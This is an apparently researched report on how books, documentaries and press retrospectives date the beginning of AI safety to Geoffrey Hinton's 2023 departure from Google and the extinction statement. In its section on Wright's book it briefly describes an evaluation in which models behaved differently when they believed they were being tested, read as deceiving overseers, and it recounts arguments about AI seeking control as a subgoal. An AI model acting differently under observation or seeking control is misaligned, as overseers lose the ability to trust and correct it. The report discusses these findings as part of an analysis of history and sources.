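# Popular histories that date the start of AI safety to Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google

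## What happened in May 2023, and what "the start of AI safety" can mean

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the harm that would follow if people lost control of them. Many popular histories of the subject (books, films, podcasts, press retrospectives) open in May 2023. On May 1, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had quit Google and wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On May 30, a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. In this report, "the 2023 founding story" means the account in which concern about AI risk begins with these two events.

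Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe. The 2023 founding story is mostly about this risk, though safety work also covers less drastic failures. Much of the technical work concerns the alignment problem, which Sara Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as the problem of ensuring that AI does what humans want it to do.

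AI ethics research studies harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Its researchers' own account of who warned first does not start with Hinton. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has been a main source of money for AI safety.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of text. ChatGPT soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

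In March 2023 OpenAI followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, about a week later. The institute, another nonprofit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Press coverage followed a week after the printed date, on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and named Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak at the top of its article. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

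Besides worrying about extinction, the letter's signatories asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The footnotes cite both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on existential risk, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. A second warning letter followed within days, from 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society about four decades old.

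Hinton signed neither letter, but in late March he gave an interview to *CBS Mornings*, as CBS News noted in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". He also said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or fewer. The remark about extinction was loose and came just after some talk about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant it. But he made it on national television about five weeks before the *Times* article, while he still worked for Google.

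### Hinton's departure

In 2023 Hinton was a 75-year-old, British-born professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He had worked since 1972 on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data, and for much of that time few of his colleagues thought the approach would work. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled fellow graduate students asking why he bothered. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for their company, and Hinton worked at Google half time from 2013. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and journalists began calling the three the "godfathers" of AI.

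Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He told Nobel Prize Outreach, in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), that he hoped it would make him more credible when he said that language models really do understand what they are saying. The podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests that he may be better known for leaving Google and for his campaign afterward than for his science.

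Hinton left Google in April, but the news became public in May. Cade Metz, who wrote the *Times* article, interviewed him at home in Toronto in the last week of April. By then Hinton had told Google that he was resigning, and that Thursday he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company.

Most of what Hinton told Metz concerned risks nearer than extinction. His immediate fear was that false photos, videos and text would leave the average person unable to tell what is true. He also worried about jobs and about the race between Google and Microsoft, which he thought might be impossible to stop. He expected a later threat to humanity from systems that learn unexpected behaviour from their data, once companies and individuals let them write and run computer code on their own. He changed his mind about the timing during 2022, when companies were training models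 on far more text and he came to think that the models were overtaking human intelligence in some respects. He said "a few people believed" that machines could become smarter than people, but he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, a view he said he "obviously" no longer held.

He explained the mechanism two days later at a conference that Brown covered for MIT. He said that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, meaning intermediate steps toward the task people have assigned. Because more control over the world helps with almost any task, a capable system would work out that getting control is a good subgoal, and if it got carried away with that, "we're in trouble".

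He was less clear about what he wanted done. He told Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", because he expected many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and because China would gain a big lead if America stopped. These positions are hard to reconcile, and a reader who knew only the *Times* version would think he supported the pause letter.

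Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak out about the risks of AI, and that he had not wanted to "publicly criticize Google or other companies" before resigning. Together, these statements could suggest that he left in order to attack Google, which Hinton denied on Twitter the same day. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quoted him as saying that he had left so that he "could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that "Google has acted very responsibly." DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported the denial the next day. Hinton soon softened it, writing "Maybe I over-reacted" and adding that he was "just correcting a nuance". His correction rejects criticism of Google as a motive but doesn't dispute Metz's main claim, that he left to speak freely.

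Hinton also gave other reasons for leaving, which later accounts tend to omit. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he told the BBC. He told Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* that his reasons were "complicated". He said that technical work was getting harder at his age, that his praise for Google's record would be more credible from outside, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some degree, even when nobody tells them to. In June 2024, he told University of Edinburgh interviewers that he left "because I was old", and then "used the opportunity to warn about the dangers of AI". He may have reordered his motives in hindsight, but the BBC quotation shows that he cited age from the start, so an account in which he resigned only to raise the alarm is incomplete. It is unclear how much each reason counted.

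His regret was also simplified, and more quickly. Metz had written that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, then quoted Hinton's wry remark that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The BBC's report dropped the qualification and said Hinton "now regretted his work". By October, U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) reported that he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential.

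### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

*Transcript* (Justin Hendrix, 2023) records an exchange in which Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an older line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then supposed that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked about those, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, observed that Altman had still not named his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said the worst outcome would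 be for the industry to "cause significant harm to the world", and added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction. The senators spent far more time on elections, copyright, privacy and local news than on extinction.

Two weeks later Altman signed a much more explicit one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center kept it short deliberately. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". A short text could also unite experts who disagreed about which risks were most serious or what to do.

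The May statement differed from the pause letter mainly in that it committed its signatories to no particular action. Signing the March letter meant calling for a halt to one's own work or a competitor's, and few people at the leading labs did so. The heads of those labs signed the May statement, though a sceptic could say that they gave up nothing by signing. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a similar point from the Center's preamble, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement should make this easier.

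Roose reported more than 350 signatories at release and named the executives first: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He then named Hinton and Bengio, and noted that LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) led with Altman and Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton first. It also listed professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia, none of whom Roose mentioned. The Center had shown the statement early on to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it reached the big labs from there, so he connected the two events of the founding story from the beginning.

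### Four things a start can date

Whether "AI safety started in May 2023" is true depends on what the speaker means by "AI safety". An idea starts when somebody first states it. A research field starts when people publish on a question and build on one another's results. Funded institutions start when somebody pays for an organisation to work on the problem, and a public issue starts when voters, editors and legislators begin to argue about it. These dates can be years apart, and people who disagree about when AI safety began are often dating different things.

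If "the start of AI safety" means the idea that machine intelligence might end humanity, it began before May 2023. The line that Blumenthal read to Altman shows that Altman himself had expressed the idea before anyone collected signatures for the extinction statement.

The pause letter's footnotes cite work from an existing research field. Besides Bostrom's book, the Future of Life Institute cited Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the problem of controlling AI, and a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo on alignment in deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems. It also cited a 2022 paper co-written by Hendrycks on how to analyse existential risk in AI research. All three were published before ChatGPT was released.

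The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, was already a funded organisation. On the day of the statement it had a director, a weekly newsletter and a mission of "research, field-building, and advocacy", and it had verified the signatories by email or personal contact.

The case for dating the start of AI safety to 2023 is strongest if "start" means when it became a public issue. "A year ago we couldn't have had this hearing," Senator Josh Hawley said on 16 May, according to Hendrix's transcript, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He was talking about ChatGPT and similar systems, and did not mention Hinton, who had resigned two weeks earlier.

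## How books, films and press retrospectives date the beginning

The strongest claim a popular history can make about 2023 is that concern about AI risk began that year. This is false, because the idea, the research field and the funded institutions all existed earlier. The weaker claim that the concern went mainstream in 2023 is compatible with an earlier start. A history can also open in 2023 and say nothing about the years before, but a reader who knows no other account may still conclude that nobody had worried until then.

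Seven works show how writers and directors handle the start date of AI safety. Two are 2026 documentaries, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* and Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Two are books, Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The other three are press pieces, namely The Week's end-of-year review *2023* (2023), Gizmodo's short retrospective item *The experts tell us to be scared*, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), a Fortune article by the magazine's business editor, Nick Lichtenberg.

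None of the seven works states that concern about AI risk began in 2023. The Week's review implies it, since every warning it includes dates from that year. Gizmodo's item makes the milder claim that warnings grew much louder in 2023. Lichtenberg's article and the two books give 2023 a special place but also mention older worries. Neither film, as reviewers describe them, dates the beginning.

Seven works are far too few to show how common the 2023 founding story is. Most of them feature Hinton or the extinction statement prominently, so they are probably not typical of writing about AI. The count omits Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Parmy Olson's *Supremacy*, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and the podcast *The Last Invention*, and including them could change it.

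| Work | Opens with | First to warn | Warning from before 2023 | Claim about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt's film | Hinton at home in 2025 | Hinton | Elon Musk, in an old clip | None |
| *The AI Doc* | Roher expecting his first child | A group of AI safety figures | None that reviewers mention | None |
| *The God Test* | Wright's 1983 interview with Hinton | Hinton, in the 2023 *Times* story | Yudkowsky's, undated | The year Wright looked again |
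| Yudkowsky and Soares | The extinction statement | Its signatories | The authors' own earlier work | The story opens there |
| Lichtenberg | A resignation in September 2026 | The Anthropic employee who resigned | An idea that "circulated for years" | The count starts there |
| The Week | ChatGPT's success | Signatories of the pause letter | None | Implies that fear began then |
| Gizmodo | Warnings from "certain sects" in AI | The same unnamed "sects" | They "have always warned" | Asserts that warnings grew louder |

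### A growing chorus

Theara Coleman's review in The Week comes closest to the founding story. She begins with ChatGPT, which its makers had expected to be a curiosity, and the money that followed it. More than one in four dollars invested in American startups that year went to an AI-related company. She writes that "it wasn't long before the excitement turned to fear" and people "began to wonder" whether these apps would one day take their jobs. She then covers the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, in that order.

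Coleman moves from jobs to threats to humanity without mentioning that anyone had raised those threats before, so the fear of extinction appears to be a reaction to ChatGPT's launch. Her sentences are defensible if read strictly, because people could only fear losing their jobs to ChatGPT once it existed, and an end-of-year review has reason to stay within its year.

She also puts Hinton's departure "a few months" after the pause letter, though the gap was about six weeks. She then writes that he signed "another" open letter in May, which could wrongly suggest that he had signed the one in March.

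Coleman writes in *The Week* that Hinton retired "to join the growing chorus of experts" warning about risks to humanity. The phrase comes from Metz's original *Times* report, which said Hinton had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics" who said that companies were racing toward danger with their generative AI products. That danger includes false information and lost jobs as well as anything worse. Coleman's version changes the critics to experts and narrows the danger to threats to humanity.

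Others were already warning about AI when Hinton left Google. Metz's report on his departure described both of that spring's warning letters before explaining that Hinton had signed neither, so readers would have learned that at least two groups had issued warnings before he did. A day later, the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) also presented him as one of several people giving warnings. Its reporter called sounding the alarm "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger as people who had done so. The report set Hinton apart as an insider from the research community.

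This claim is much narrower than the founding story, and better. But it still ties the alarm to "the ChatGPT era", which moves the start back only to November 2022.

Gizmodo's writer avoids that problem by saying that certain sects in the AI community "have always warned of its potential dangers", and that their call "grew to a blistering volume as 2023 wore on". This is the clearest statement in the sample that the warnings grew louder in 2023. It gives little information about the earlier period, because "always" doesn't specify how long, and "sects" is a dismissive word for a field with a literature. The item also describes the signatories of the extinction statement as more than 350 tech executives, all pleading for protection from their own work. Roose had reported more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, and many of the best-known signatories were academics who ran no company.

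A bolder version of the mainstreaming claim appears in *Neuron Makers*, an online history of AI, which credits the pause letter with having "put existential worry on the front pages for the first time". *Neuron Makers* otherwise describes the letter as a failure, because no lab paused and the list of signatures included a fake entry for Xi Jinping. The front-page claim could be tested by searching newspaper archives for an earlier front page about AI and human survival, but the passage cites no such search. If the claim is right, the public story starts in March with a letter that Hinton didn't sign.

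### Counting exits from 2023

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post spread far more widely than earlier ones of its kind, and Lichtenberg set out to explain why. He argued that the message itself was old, and to show this he went back over earlier warnings from people inside the leading companies:

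- In May 2023, Hinton left Google.
- In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. Jan Leike left the same month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril".
- In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number at 1,224.

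Lichtenberg calls Coxon's resignation a "safety-motivated exit or mass statement" and counts it as "at least the fifth" since 2023. That total is right if Sutskever's and Leike's exits count as one event.

The words "at least" mean his list is not strictly wrong, but it surprisingly omits the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed within a month of Hinton's departure. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories a "historic coalition" in its press release. It is hard to think of a better example of a mass statement from frontier labs, or of one closer to Lichtenberg's subject, the claim that AI could kill everyone. The list also omits Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns.

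A 2023 starting date excludes earlier departures from AI companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after disagreements about the company's direction, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, though she and the company give different accounts of how it happened. Google fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell two months later.

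Whether these departures belong on the list depends on the definition of a "safety-motivated exit." A strict definition might exclude them all, since Amodei's group left to build a competing company, and Gebru and Mitchell did not resign to warn the public about extinction. But Lichtenberg gives no definition and doesn't explain why he starts in 2023. His list therefore presents Hinton as the first person to leave an AI company over AI's dangers, which nothing in the article demonstrates. The omission of Anthropic's founders is particularly odd because the article is about someone leaving Anthropic, and the company's origin would be useful context.

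Lichtenberg thinks the idea itself is older than 2023. He writes that the extinction claim "circulated for years among AI researchers, effective-altruist forums, and figures like Hinton", while politicians mostly avoided it. This only partly corrects the impression that the list gives, because "for years", in an article from September 2026, could mean three years or thirty. Hinton is also a poor example if Lichtenberg means that he had long shared the idea, since he told Metz that until 2022 he had thought machines smarter than people were decades off.

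Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published a day earlier, was vague in the same way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Some readers took this as a blunder and others as marketing. Axios' reporters answered that influential people had "echoed" the position "for years", citing Hinton, Musk and Amodei, which shows that Hubinger's view wasn't new but not how old it was.

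Both articles also describe AI risk as reaching a general audience in September 2026, which conflicts with the claim that it went mainstream in 2023. Axios put the change in its headline. Lichtenberg writes that when Hinton quit, AI was "mostly a story of astonishment", with no public backlash for his warning to draw on. He finds that the earlier resignations drew much smaller audiences, and he treats remarks by sitting senators as a sign that politicians could now discuss the subject safely.

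He probably overstates how quiet 2023 was. Just over two weeks after Hinton's departure became public, Senator Blumenthal read out Altman's line about a threat to humanity's existence at a Senate hearing. Still, if journalists in both 2023 and 2026 could believe they were watching the worry enter public life, "the year it went mainstream" is a less definite date than it sounds.

### What Hinton told the *Times*

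Lichtenberg's summary of the 2023 interview deserves a closer check because later writers copy sentences like it. He writes that Hinton left Google specifically to talk openly about risk, and that Hinton told the *Times* he had once expected general AI to take decades but now thought it would come sooner. The same sentence ends with Hinton "putting odds of AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%."

Most of this matches what Metz reported, although Hinton gave other reasons for leaving elsewhere.

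The percentage is wrong. The *Times* report gives no estimate of the odds. Five weeks earlier, on *CBS Mornings*, Hinton had declined to be more precise than somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The range of 10 to 20 per cent comes from late 2024, after he had won the Nobel Prize. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* gave it as his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades, and noted that he had previously put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent. Lichtenberg therefore dated the estimate about a year and a half too early, dropped the time limit, and broadened extinction to "catastrophe".

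The sentence dates the odds to May 2023, even though it could be read generously to mean that Hinton told the *Times* about the timeline and gave the odds to someone else. Axios had avoided the mistake by writing only that Hinton "has estimated" a 10 to 20 per cent chance, with no date or interviewer.

According to a note under the Fortune article, its journalists used generative AI as a research tool and an editor checked the facts. It is impossible to tell whether the misplaced figure came from the tool or from a person.

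This slip changes the account of what happened in 2023. In his interview with Metz, Hinton talked mainly about fake images, jobs and a commercial race, and described the threat to humanity as "down the road". Adding the percentage gives a history of AI risk a far better opening scene, but it wrongly has him resigning and announcing the odds of disaster on the same day.

Fortune (2026), in a June interview with Robert Wright, described Hinton as having resigned from Google DeepMind "expressing regret at his creation". This omits the qualification to his regret that the BBC also omitted in 2023.

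### Hinton as the first voice

Holt's film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2026 and aired on Channel 4 in Britain in November. In the festival's programme note, *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, Jarod Neece billed it as "the definitive documentary on AI's origins, told by the people who built it". "Origins" here refers to the technology. The film is a history of how a handful of people made AI, and it covers the dangers through what those people now think of their work.

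According to Elements of Madness' *Sarcastically titled documentary* (2026), the film starts with Hinton in 2025, jumps back to 1986 and then moves roughly forward, returning to him as its anchor. New York Theater's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) describes him pottering about his island home and picking up insects, an interest inherited from his father, a well-known entomologist. "My main mission now is to warn people how dangerous AI could be," he says. The film then introduces Demis Hassabis, now head of Google DeepMind, as a nine-year-old chess prodigy who says he likes winning.

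A viewer therefore hears the warning from Hinton first. TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026) places Musk third in the sequence, in archive footage where he calls AI "our biggest existential threat" and says that with it "we are literally summoning the demon." Musk made those remarks in 2014, nine years before Hinton left Google. Altman follows, telling the Senate in May 2023 that the technology could "go quite wrong".

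So the film contains plain evidence against a 2023 beginning, but it uses the clip of Musk's old warning to show how far he has moved, in the opposite direction from Hinton. Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc* reports that Holt highlights Musk's turn from AI sceptic to one of the technology's most public enthusiasts, through his company xAI. In the film, Hinton calls Musk "completely irresponsible". Viewers would learn that Musk worried about AI early on, but would have little reason to ask who else did or where he got the idea.

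The archive material could also mislead viewers, more subtly, about when Hinton became worried. Holt's researchers found footage from the late 1980s in which people in a television studio laugh at him for believing that computers might one day think. In *BTS* (Creamer, 2026), a behind-the-scenes piece for the trade magazine Televisual, Holt wrote that the laughs "feel chilling now". But the studio was laughing at a prediction that AI would work, which Hinton made as an enthusiast. He had been right about the technology for decades before he became alarmed by it. Another review, Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders*, gets the sequence right by calling him a founder turned whistleblower. An audience that sees him mocked in the 1980s and then warning in 2025 could easily conclude that he had been warning of danger for forty years while everyone ignored him.

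Holt's own dating is looser than his film's structure. He told Creamer that Channel 4 approached the team in 2024 and that, luckily for them, Hinton "had just left" Google to speak about safety. According to Variety, work on the film began in September 2024, some sixteen months after the resignation. Holt's use of "just" for a gap that long suggests how firmly the departure had come to define Hinton as a subject. But Holt divides the history of AI at the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and neither his account nor the reviews show him claiming that AI risk began with Hinton or in 2023.

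The film's omissions are harder to judge from reviews alone. Besides Hinton, Hassabis, Musk and Altman, the reviewers mention Sutskever, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, engineers from the companies, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after a long involvement with a chatbot. They mention nobody from the research literature that the pause letter cited, though a two-hour film may include people its reviewers skip. If those researchers are absent, one reason is that the festival billed the film as a story told by the people who built AI, which excludes most of those who warned about it early.

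Wright's *The God Test* gives Hinton an even more personal role. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an excerpt published by Fortune, Wright (2026) recalls meeting Hinton for a *Wilson Quarterly* article when both the journal and the scientist were obscure. Wright told Audible that this meeting comes at the beginning of the book. The article appeared in the winter 1984 issue, "and that was that". Forty years later, he came across the *Times* story headlined "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". He reread his old article, watched a 2018 lecture by Hinton, and had "a kind of epiphany".

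The epiphany was about how the technology works. In 1983 Wright had assumed, like most people in AI, that a machine could use language well only if humans built in the connection between words and their meanings. Wright says he had it exactly backwards. Large language models are never given a dictionary, and they develop their own system for representing meaning while learning to predict the next word. The alarm follows from this, because if nobody designed these abilities, nobody can be sure what other abilities will appear.

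Wright supports the point with recent experiments. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models classic tests of whether they could work out what another person knows or feels. GPT-3, from 2020, got 40 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4 got 95 per cent. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research let models discover a fake memo indicating that they were being evaluated and would not be deployed if they failed. Several did what the evaluators wanted more often during the evaluation than afterward. Wright takes this as evidence that models can deceive their overseers in pursuit of hidden goals.

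An excerpt structured this way could suggest that the danger became visible around 2023, when Hinton saw it and then Wright did. Wright concludes that it "took decades for the implications of this technology to hit" Hinton "with full force", but doesn't mention there that they had hit other people sooner.

Elsewhere, Wright does acknowledge them. Talking to Lawfare, he named Yudkowsky among the "doomers" who have warned that superintelligence might go awry. According to *The God Test* (2026), a review by Bayesian Investor, a blogger familiar with the field, Wright is dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's attempts to warn people, and one aim of Wright's book is to show him how to do it well. Since Wright is criticizing earlier warnings, he plainly doesn't believe that they started with Hinton.

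Wright, a journalist who had met Hinton early and then mostly stopped paying attention, says openly that he began paying attention again in 2023. This is an honest use of the date, but it doesn't establish when AI safety began. His recollection is vivid, but it is only one person's evidence that the departure caught the attention of people outside the field.

### Authors who had been there for years

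Yudkowsky and Soares knew that AI risk was not a new concern in 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the alignment problem, and Soares is its president. Yet according to Books That Slay's summary and analysis, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with the 2023 extinction statement, a public warning by AI scientists. The book then argues that even this warning was too mild.

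The American publisher's description follows the same order. It opens with the hundreds of "AI luminaries" who signed an open letter in 2023 and adds that the race has intensified "since then". It mentions only in the next paragraph that two of the signatories, Yudkowsky and Soares, had been studying the problem "for decades". This overstates Soares's experience, since his biography on the same page gives him just over ten years in the field. The British edition's page doesn't mention 2023 in its description of the book. It credits Yudkowsky with "more than twenty years" of influential work and with having "sparked early scientific research on the problem".

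The two descriptions suit the same book, so the 2023 opening was evidently a choice. The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It* suggests why the statement is there. Its page *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear chain reactions were possible, and compares the authors' position to his. The page then cites the statement to show that "top scientists in the field" share the concern and that sceptical readers should hear the argument out, but never treats it as the beginning of AI safety.

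The book is therefore weak evidence that the founding story comes from ignorance of the earlier history, because its two authors had lived through that history and still put May 2023 on the first page. A hurried reader might take that date as the start of the subject, but the authors correct this impression as part of their pitch.

*The AI Doc* instead starts with Roher asking his interviewees whether they would have a child today. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he began making the film shortly before he had a child and was wondering what future the next generation would face. The blogger thezvi, whose *Movie Review* recounts the film almost scene by scene, says the first set of interviews outlines the danger. It features Jeffrey Ladish, Connor Leahy, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, all from the AI safety world.

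Ladish makes much the same argument about AI seeking power as a subgoal that Hinton made in May 2023, and adds that an AI could harm people without hating them, as road builders harm ants. Leahy argues that making things smarter than humans is obviously unsafe. Technology optimists then cheer Roher up. A third group, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, worries about deepfakes, inequality and the resources AI consumes. The heads of the companies appear last.

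Hinton doesn't figure in thezvi's account, and nor does the extinction statement. The film gives its opening warnings to people from the older field, which might seem to make it the opposite of the founding story. But it has no history in it to speak of. Everybody talks in the present about the future, and a viewer would not discover whether Yudkowsky had been saying this for twenty years or had thought of it that morning. (thezvi can't recall hearing the word "alignment" in it either.)

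Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call the film a vehicle for hype with "a very naïve lens", although Bender appears in it. They also say that most of Roher's experts seem to come from *TIME*'s 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. This is their impression, and Bender is not a neutral critic, but it fits at least one case, since Yudkowsky's publishers advertise his place on that list. If they are right, 2023 influenced whom Roher chose as experts, even though the year does not appear in the film.

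Bender took part in another documentary that premiered at the same Sundance festival in January 2026, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*. She and Muldowney much prefer it and praise it as "historically grounded". Its poster advertises "the untold origins of artificial intelligence", similar to how Tribeca promoted Holt's film five months later.

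## The case for 2023 as the real beginning

People can date the beginning to 2023 and still accept that others worried earlier. In *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, granted that people in "Silicon Valley and other futurist boltholes" had discussed existential risk from AI for decades. But he thought a taboo had broken in 2023, because political leaders had now voiced the possibility in public, and he added that "there is no going back".

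His argument depends on the idea that a danger becomes a public issue when the people who control budgets and laws have to take a position on it. Until then, specialists can publish on it for decades while ministers ignore them without consequences. Climate change has two start dates for the same reason. Scientists described the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but governments didn't set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) until 1988, so a historian of climate politics could reasonably open in the 1980s. Similarly, a history of AI safety can open in 2023, when heads of government, company heads and leading scientists began to treat extinction from AI as a matter for policy.

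### What governments set up

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues had broken German codes during the Second World War. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. He listed its results for MPs a week later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023):

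- Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the risks of the most capable AI systems.
- The same countries agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, inspired by the IPCC's work, with Yoshua Bengio as chair.
- Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.
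- South Korea and France agreed to host two more summits.

None of this was binding. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was "not a treaty" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He thought the biggest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda, and said that back in the summer he would probably have been happy with that as the main outcome.

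The summit also covered much more than extinction. Chace noticed that the declaration doesn't contain the word "existential", although it mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control. Clifford counted bias as a safety risk too. At one session, government researchers demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. So it would be more accurate to say that governments took up dangerous AI in general, with loss of control as one of many concerns.

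The new institutes are better evidence for the 2023 case than the declaration. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute, which he called the world's first. The United States announced its own the day before the summit opened. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), only AI companies had been able to do the institutes' kind of safety testing until then. The British institute had £100 million in public money, around ten times the American budget. By January 2025 its staff had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

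British officials first asked the companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them, so outsiders can't tell how much its work has improved safety. Still, a real change came in 2023, when a government began employing people to check whether an AI system could help somebody build a weapon or could escape its makers' control.

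### What officials said had moved them

*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) is the clearest official document to give the extinction statement as a reason for acting. Sunak read the statement out in full at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" gave such warnings. He then announced the institute.

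Other leaders used the statement in much the same way. On 12 June UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He spoke favourably of an AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy and promised an advisory body. But he was launching a policy brief about lies and hatred online, and he insisted that the new alarm must not distract people from that damage. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address (ANSA, 2023) and called for a global AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so European regulation was already well under way for other reasons.

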